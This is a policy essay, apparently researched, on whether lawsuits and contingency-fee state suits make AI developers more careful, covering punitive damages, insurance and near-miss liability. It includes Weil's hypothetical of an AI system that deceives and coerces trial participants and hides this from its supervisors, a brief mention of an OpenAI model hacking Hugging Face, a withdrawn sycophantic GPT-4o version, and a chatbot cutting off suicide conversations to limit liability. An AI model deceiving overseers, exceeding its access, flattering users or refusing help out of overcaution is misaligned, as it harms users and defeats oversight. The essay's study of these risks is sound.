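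Contracts from other cases make contingency fees plausible here. Garcia, in *An unelected attorney general is handing lucrative contracts to favored law firms*, reports that Florida and Iowa each agreed to pay the firm Cooper & Kirk up to $50 million for suits against Snapchat. Under Florida's contract, the firm pays all costs up front and earns nothing if it loses. According to Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*, Nebraska and Arkansas also used private firms against technology platforms in 2025.

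Under Texas's contracts, for example, a firm that wins receives a percentage of the recovery or four times its hourly bill, whichever is less. Keller Postman represented Texas in a suit over Meta's use of facial recognition, which Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The firm's 11% share would have been $154 million, but its hours and expenses limited the payment to $97 million, or 6.9% of the settlement, almost the same share as the class lawyers received in *Bartz*. Payment to a second firm brought the total to $143 million.

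The table applies the Texas formula to a hypothetical case that requires $20 million of a firm's time at its ordinary rates. The last column adds a $50 million cap like Florida's.

| State's recovery | Firm's fee | Chance of winning needed to break even | With a $50 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $11 million | Loses money even if certain to win | Same |
| $500 million | $55 million | 36% | 40% |
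| $2 billion | $80 million | 25% | 40% |

A state that depends on such a firm can sue without an injured client, but the potential recovery still has to be large. The firm would earn nothing from an order to test agents more safely unless the defendant also had to pay penalties.

Firms can take cases with a lower chance of winning if they reuse the same work in several states. When Texas announced its suit, Paxton's office listed the alleged harms in almost the same words Florida's complaint had used nearly five months earlier. If repeating the case in another state took only $2 million of work, a firm could earn up to $8 million under the Texas formula, so a $100 million recovery would be worth pursuing at a 25% chance of winning.

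### Public cases and private profit

Companies have argued that a lawyer exercising the government's power should not profit from the result. In *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), California's supreme court disqualified a private lawyer whom a city had hired to act against an adult bookstore. The city had agreed to pay him twice as much per hour if he won.

The same court was more permissive in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010). Cities and counties had hired contingency lawyers for a public nuisance suit against lead paint manufacturers, who argued that the fee made the prosecution unfair. The court allowed the arrangement provided that government lawyers with no stake in the fee controlled the case, could veto the private lawyers' decisions and kept the sole power to settle. The companies also had to be free to contact those government lawyers directly.

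In *Santa Clara*, the court distinguished *Clancy*, the bookstore case, partly because the lead paint suit did not threaten a continuing business or anyone's freedom of speech. OpenAI could argue that its position is closer to the bookstore's, because Florida and Texas want to keep minors off a service it sells today. It may also claim constitutional protection for what ChatGPT writes. But *Santa Clara* binds only California's courts, and ProPublica found that California's attorney general had signed no contingency contracts since 2015. In *American Bankers Management v. Heryford* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states also rejected a due-process challenge to a contingency fee in a suit for civil penalties. It compared the fee arrangement to long-standing laws that let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

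A contract can require government control of a case without ensuring it. The Oklahoma attorney general's *Contract for Legal Services*, for example, requires firms to let the attorney general review important drafts and take part in major decisions. But an office that hires a firm because it lacks the staff or expertise for a case may find it hard to supervise that firm closely.

Paxton says that technology companies have "practically unlimited resources" and that his office needs help to match them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies in *Texas Lawmakers Should Keep Trial Lawyers Out of Taxpayers Pockets* that Texas already employs more than 700 lawyers. That is a good objection to Paxton's contracts, but it would be much weaker against a small state such as Montana. Chris Toth, who used to run the national association of attorneys general, told ProPublica that outside lawyers make sense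 for small states but that large ones should have the expertise in-house.

Darren McCarty, who once led civil litigation for Texas, worries that private lawyers concentrate on money and neglect orders that would change a company's behaviour. Two settlements with Google fit his concern. In 2022, a coalition of 40 states won $392 million over location tracking, along with new privacy disclosures and limits on sharing users' locations. Texas, using a private firm, later won $1.38 billion in privacy cases, but Google said the settlement placed no new restrictions on its practices. The cases covered different claims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

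Florida tries to prevent poor bargains in advance. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) requires the attorney general to find in writing that a contingency contract is cost-effective and in the public interest. Florida also puts most such contracts out to competitive bidding, which Texas does not require.

### Who gets sued, and who gets the money

Most state attorneys general are elected politicians. Paxton sued OpenAI while running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose Grok chatbot competes with ChatGPT. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, which had let users make sexualised fake images of real people, including children. California had opened an investigation. The timing doesn't make the claims against OpenAI wrong, but an attorney general may not act for users harmed by a politically favoured company.

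*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, notes that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans. By contrast, 42 attorneys general from both parties joined the 2023 litigation against Meta over harm to young users. California's suit and the 42-state subpoena suggest that concern about OpenAI is also bipartisan.

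Meta settled with the states in August 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) puts the settlement at $16.7 billion, about eleven times what Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*. Platformer says the same consumer protection strategy won $942 million from Meta, so the two figures may cover different cases or payments. Either amount gives attorneys general reason to try the strategy again. Many of their claims against OpenAI closely follow those against Meta, including the accusations that OpenAI designed its product to keep users engaged and collected children's data without proper consent.

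A large settlement doesn't necessarily compensate the people who were harmed. Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas over facial recognition went to the state, while Facebook users in Illinois shared in the company's BIPA settlement. States have spent only a small part of their tobacco settlement money on preventing smoking. The main opioid settlements have stricter terms, which require states to spend most of the money on treatment, prevention and other responses to the epidemic. A settlement with OpenAI could likewise set money aside for injured users or independent safety testing, but only if the states negotiate for it.

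OpenAI is also less able than Meta to absorb a very large settlement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted around 80 injury and state suits against it by mid-October, plus 29 over copyright, and argued that its lawyers must now be considering bankruptcy. If OpenAI went bankrupt and a court sold its assets, federal law would generally rank the states' penalties behind injured people's claims. That ranking does not apply automatically in a reorganisation or an ordinary settlement, and a state that settles early could be paid long before the families in San Francisco reach a jury.

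## Whether the suits that are brought make AI developers more careful

One argument for letting families, authors, tenants and states sue AI companies is that the prospect of paying damages makes the companies more careful. This deterrence argument assumes that developers weigh the damages they expect to pay against the cost of preventing harm, and that those damages roughly match the harm their systems cause. If both assumptions are true, a developer will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because doing so saves it money.

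Companies weigh liability, but they discount it because big cases take years. A company that discounts future money at 15% a year treats a $10 million payment six years away as $4.3 million today. The executive who rushed a launch may have left by then. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, add that when a corporation pays punitive damages, the cost often falls on shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. Shareholders can replace managers who keep losing them money, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A bigger problem is that companies may never pay for much of the harm they cause.

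### How much of the harm companies pay for

If a company ends up paying for a share q of the harm it causes, its expected liability is q times the harm. When an AI system would cause $10 million of harm and q is 0.1, the company expects to pay $1 million. It would not spend $3 million on a fix that prevented all of the harm, even though the fix would leave society $7 million better off.

A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/q, which here means awarding ten times the harm in each successful case. Polinsky and Shavell argue that, for deterrence purposes, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Judge Richard Posner made a similar point in *Kemezy v. Peters* (1996), reprinted in CALI's *Punitive Damages*. He reasoned that someone who assaults people and gets caught half the time will discount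 the cost of each assault by half.

Funding rules affect q directly. If half the people a system harms realise what caused the harm, a fifth of those find someone to pay for a case, half of those win or settle, and they recover 80% of their losses on average, then q is 0.04, and damages would have to be 25 times the harm. A rule that doubled the share of people who find funding would double q without changing what the company is liable for.

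American courts rarely allow such large multiples. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not because the company was likely to escape a suit. Under the usual ceiling of nine times the compensation, total damages are at most ten times the harm, which restores the incentive only if the company pays for at least a tenth of the harm. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court set a one-to-one limit for maritime cases, which is enough only if the company pays for at least half of the harm. *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, a critique of the decision, argues that this ratio has no sound scientific basis.

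Larger damages would also change q. A contingency lawyer who takes a third of a $50,000 claim with a 60% chance of winning expects $10,000, and will turn the case down if the work costs $40,000. Multiplying the damages by ten raises the expected fee to $100,000. Once lawyers accept these cases, the company pays ten times the harm far more often than one time in ten, and it may become too cautious. A court would have to estimate what q will be after the award, and nobody knows how to do that precisely.

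A low q matters less under negligence, where a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) makes this point about defendants who can't pay in full, and it also applies to those who may not be sued. Suppose reasonable care costs $1 million and reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $8 million, and q is 0.2. Under strict liability, care saves the company only $400,000 in expected damages, so it won't spend the $1 million. Under negligence, care ends its liability and saves $2 million.

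Lawsuits can make AI developers more careful only if courts can say what reasonable care is. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains that a claimant has to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems safe. Courts also tend to consider how carefully a company carried out an activity, and seldom whether it should have started. For example, a court may hold a driver who hits a pedestrian liable for speeding, but not for deciding to drive.

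The evidence on whether damages improve safety is mixed. Viscusi (1998) compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. But a manufacturer that sells one design nationwide faces punitive damages in most states, wherever its factories are, so comparing states could miss much of the effect. An AI company that offers the same model everywhere has the same exposure.

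Hospitals are easier to compare because they are local. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries to patients generally became more common afterwards. Texas was one of the five, and lawyers there had told researchers that they were turning malpractice cases away. Together, these findings are probably the best evidence that care can decline when lawyers stop bringing cases, though hospitals have been sued for decades and AI developers for only a few years.

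### Too many suits and too few

More suits are not necessarily better. Shavell (1997) explains in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* that people may sue too often because they ignore the legal costs a suit imposes on others, or too seldom because they ignore its effect on how careful other potential defendants will be.

A user might lose $1 million because of an AI system's error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. If the user is certain to win and each side spends $300,000 on the suit, suing is well worth it for the user. But the two sides together spend $600,000 to transfer money from one to the other, without making anyone safer.

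Suppose a billing assistant overcharges a million people by $5 each, and a $50,000 fix would stop it. Nobody will sue over $5. If the company expected a suit anyway, it would buy the fix and prevent $5 million of harm, and the legal system would spend nothing because no suit would be brought.

The formulas for when a suit is profitable don't directly include what it would have cost the defendant to prevent the harm. Under negligence, that cost partly determines the chance of winning, but under strict liability or a statute with fixed damages it may not matter at all. A funding rule that encourages all suits equally will therefore encourage some that make nobody safer. Class actions and one-way fee-shifting deter more harm where prevention is cheap, as it may well be when a company can fix the problem for everyone by changing one setting.

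The safety that lawsuits add has to be worth their legal costs, which are high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against excessive litigation, estimated in 2022 that claimants received 53 cents of every dollar of American tort costs. At that rate, paying claimants $53 million costs another $47 million. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* says 70 to 80 cents of every dollar go to lawyers and administration, which looks too high given the Chamber's estimate.

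### Where the safety budget goes

The value of q varies enormously between kinds of harm. If it were 0.1 for all of them, companies would do too little about every kind. In the earlier example of 10,000 misled Air Canada customers, the airline paid for about a thousandth of the harm. In *Bartz*, Anthropic paid about 200 times what the lost sales might have been worth. A multiple of that size makes sense if companies that copy books usually escape suits, but it also gives a developer far more reason to check its book licences than its chatbot's advice on refunds.

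Suppose an AI company is considering two safety projects that cost $3 million each. One would make severe injuries less likely and the other would reduce small financial losses.

| | Expected harm now | Harm prevented | q | Damages saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | $20 million | $8 million | 0.5 | $4 million |
| Small losses from bad advice | $60 million | $30 million | 0.01 | $300,000 |

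The company will pay for the first project but not the second, even though the second would prevent almost four times as much harm. Making injury suits easier to fund wouldn't change that. If the company has only one team that could do either job, easier funding could even make matters worse by giving that team more injury work.

Some harms are easier to sue over than others, which also affects how a company handles a single risk. A chatbot that ends every conversation in which someone mentions suicide leaves fewer damaging transcripts. Some users may lose a source of help, but their families cannot easily sue over help the chatbot didn't give. A developer that responds only to liability will therefore overlook much of the good its chatbot does.

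Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. In the Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI, for example, the families rely heavily on the fact that the company's systems flagged the shooter's account. A company that had never looked for violent users would have had no such record, although the families could then have argued that it should have looked.

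A developer could save money by not testing its model for flaws. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm, and a fix would cost $8 million. If the company doesn't test for the flaw, claimants would have a 10% chance of proving fault, so its expected damages are $1 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, that chance rises to 60%, and the company would buy the fix to avoid an expected $30 million in damages. Even if the test is free, testing therefore has an expected cost of $1.6 million. Not testing saves the company an expected $600,000 but exposes the public to an expected $10 million of harm.

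Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness. They can also presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, as the new European product liability rules do. But this presumption can't provide the results of a test nobody ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules will fully solve the problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts have to check whether developers are investigating the risks.

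### Harms too large to pay for

Liability gives developers the least reason to be careful about the largest harms. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe before it injures someone, and afterwards the company may be unable to pay the damages. Clearview couldn't have paid even tens of millions of dollars, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people.

Shavell showed in 1986 that people have less incentive to be careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They may take too little care, and may also take up an activity they should have avoided. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

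Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $200 million. That means q can't exceed 0.1, even if every victim sues and wins. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save the developer nothing. As Weil writes in Noema, a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

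A developer's high market value gives only limited assurance that it could pay damages. That value depends mostly on the profits investors expect, and those expectations could collapse after a disaster, before any victim obtained a judgment.

Insurance could help, because insurers would charge more for dangerous systems. But Shavell found that people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. Insurance also improves safety only if insurers can see how careful the customer is. They can easily check that a company has a locked server room, but it is much harder to judge whether its staff take warning signs in a new model seriously. If insurers can't judge this, a company with full cover may take less care than one with none.

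Some insurers are instead withdrawing from AI risks. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, wrote in Tufts Now in May 2026 that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear very large losses. Some exclude certain AI incidents, while others sell new AI policies that mostly cover a narrow set of risks. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Exclusions can also lead to disputes, because it may be hard to prove whether AI played a part in an incident such as a cyberattack.

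An insurance exclusion for AI may make a large developer more careful, because the developer has to pay damages out of its own money. The same exclusion may make a small clinic that uses an AI system not worth suing. If the system causes a patient $400,000 of harm and the clinic's insurance covers it, a lawyer who takes a third of the recovery would get about $133,000. If the policy excludes AI and the clinic has only $100,000, the lawyer would get at most about $33,000 and would probably decline the case.

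Shavell (2005) considered whether the law should require people to have a minimum amount of assets, or insurance, before they do something dangerous. An asset requirement gives them more to lose, and an insurance requirement brings in an insurer that will charge for risk. But asset requirements also keep out people who can't meet them, even when their activity would be worthwhile despite the danger, and the effect of compulsory insurance depends on how well insurers can observe care. Enough coverage may not be available for the largest AI risks. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at Filan's figure of roughly $10 million a life.

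### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when something smaller goes wrong. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

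Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But when the developer released the system, it couldn't have been sure that the misbehavior would be so limited. Suppose a jury finds that the release carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million to each participant. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still could.

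The award would also depend on whether preventing the smaller harm tends to prevent the larger one. Otherwise developers might eliminate the embarrassing failures that lead to suits and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the damages formula to give a lot of weight to the link between preventing one harm and preventing the other.

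The award must also be larger if a near miss is less likely to happen first and end in a judgment. A $2 billion award gives the developer an expected cost of $2 billion only if that outcome is almost certain. If the chance is 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the most that insurers usually cover. Weil agrees that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. He also points out that companies respond to what they expect to pay, so a clear rule could make them careful even if no near miss ever happened.

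Funding for a near-miss case would depend almost entirely on whether courts had already accepted the rule. Suppose a law firm would have to spend $30 million on experts and lawyers' time to prove the catastrophic risk, and its fee is one third of any recovery.

| Damages allowed | Total award | Firm's fee if it wins | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $10 million | $3.3 million | Loses money even if certain to win |
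| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $100 million | $33 million | 90% |
| Weil's full award | $2.01 billion | $670 million | 4.5% |

Once courts had settled that they would allow punitive damages of 200 times the compensation without proof of malice, firms would compete for these clients and might bring cases in which the danger was largely imaginary. There could then be too many suits, in Shavell's terms. Until the rule is settled, a firm has to multiply its chance of winning the case by the chance that judges will adopt the rule. If the product is 1%, the expected fee is $6.7 million, and no firm that needs a profit would spend $30 million on the case. The first case would therefore need a state or a non-profit with unusually generous donors.

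An OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face is the closest event so far to the near miss Weil describes. Iowa's suit doesn't seek damages for harm that might have happened. Hugging Face works with most AI developers, so it has commercial reasons not to sue one of them.

Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his proposal. He noted that courts hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice on punitive damages either, though they are much more prestigious than he is. He would prefer legislators to set the rule in advance, together with strict liability and a requirement to carry more insurance as models become more dangerous. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes the same combination. Compulsory insurance wouldn't depend on anyone suing first, so the funding problem would affect it least, provided insurers are willing to sell the cover.

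### Objections from those who expect liability to do harm

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that lawsuits would slow useful AI products and give developers little guidance. It says courts hear an unrepresentative selection of disputes and decide them years later, when the technology has changed. It also argues that when different firms build, adapt and deploy a model, none of them can predict how a court will divide the blame, and that only large companies can bear that uncertainty. R Street prefers industry standards, supervised trials of new products and quick ways of resolving common complaints.

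The complaint about selection and delay is well founded. Four years after Derek Mobley sued, other makers of hiring software probably still know little about what the law requires of them. The claim about small companies is more doubtful. A contingency firm has little to gain from suing a start-up with few assets, and the start-up can lose only what it has, so it often has less reason than a large company to be careful.

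R Street also warns that liability could hold back driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. This can happen when companies pay for a larger share of the harm their cars cause than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers cause $100 million of injuries a year and a driverless fleet on the same roads would cause $20 million. If the company pays in full, but the human drivers carry so little insurance that they pay for only 15%, the company owes $20 million and the drivers owe $15 million.

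Weil's general reply is that liability discourages an activity only when its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments should directly subsidise benefits to the public instead of excusing companies from paying for injuries. That is right in principle, but the subsidy the driverless fleet would need may never come. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because courts can consider those wider benefits under a negligence rule.

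Dean Ball worries in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that tort liability could end the rapid growth software companies have enjoyed while courts mostly let them disclaim responsibility. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risks between developers and business customers and provide compensation for outsiders. A reader replied that people injured by an AI system often have no contract with its developer, and that high legal costs hurt an injured person more than a company. The reader would make litigation cheaper instead of removing the right to sue.

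In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their systems. The Tumbler Ridge families' claims largely concern such misuse, so under such a law they might have had no case to fund. The certifying body would then have to make OpenAI careful. It might hesitate to be strict because developers could choose among competing bodies, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

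Ball also doubts that liability does much about catastrophic risks, because managers tend to ignore extreme losses. This is an objection to the premise that companies weigh what they expect to pay, so larger damages wouldn't answer it. Weil would answer that an insurer has to price the risk even if managers ignore it.

Weil's main argument against relying on regulation is that officials don't know how to make advanced AI safe. Liability leaves companies to work that out, and gives them a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires. In a 1984 article, Shavell found that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than officials do, but worse when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. AI developers know far more about the risks than any agency, but they can't pay for a catastrophe and rarely face suits over diffuse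 harm. This favours regulation for catastrophes and diffuse harm, and more reliance on liability for serious injuries to identifiable people.

### What companies changed after families sued

Character.AI and OpenAI both introduced protections for minors soon after parents sued them, but journalists, regulators and legislators were also pressing them during the same weeks.

| Date | Suits and other pressure | What the company did |
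|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI on the 22nd | Within a day, Character.AI announces pop-ups about a suicide helpline, stricter limits on content for minors and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue on the 9th. Texas's attorney general announces an investigation on the 12th | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers on the 12th |
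| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children on the 25th. The Raines sue OpenAI on the 26th | OpenAI acknowledges on the 26th that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies on the 11th. Parents testify in the Senate on the 16th | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages on the 16th and launches parental controls on the 29th |
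| October 2025 | California's governor signs a companion chatbot law on the 13th. Senators propose banning AI companions for minors on the 28th | Character.AI says on the 29th that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

The timing suggests that the suits mattered, particularly in August 2025. But a company that can respond on the day a suit arrives has probably been working on the changes already, or has heard from a reporter that the suit was coming. The damages at stake were also small for OpenAI. Even a $50 million award to the Raines would have been less than half of one per cent of its roughly $13 billion revenue in 2025.

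Character.AI's most drastic step, ending open-ended chats for minors, came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge refused to dismiss her main claims. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation isn't conclusive, because the company was still defending the lawsuit and had reason not to credit it. But the decision came one day after senators proposed banning the product for minors, and a ban would have cost the company more than any single verdict.

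Meta made similar changes without a prominent wrongful death suit over its chatbots. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. OpenAI also withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of its release, after users complained and before any family had sued.

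Bad publicity can therefore be enough to make developers more careful, but the suits produced much of the publicity. The Raines' complaint made Adam's conversations public, and his father and Garcia both testified at the Senate hearing. A newspaper might have found the families anyway, but lawyers working on contingency had gone through months of messages and could file them in court. So a suit can affect a company's behaviour much more than the damages alone would, at least when the story is as shocking as a child's death. A suit over thousands of small overcharges is unlikely to attract as much attention.

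The changes also followed the pressure closely. They mostly concerned minors, although many people in the later suits were adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would relax some of the restrictions it had imposed over mental health concerns, because it now had better tools to address them. Three weeks later, lawyers filed the seven November suits against OpenAI, most of them over harm to adults.

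No public evidence yet shows how many injuries the changes have prevented. Parental controls work only if parents set them up, and age estimates can be wrong. OpenAI and Character.AI could compare dangerous conversations before and after each change, but publishing disappointing results would give the families' lawyers evidence.
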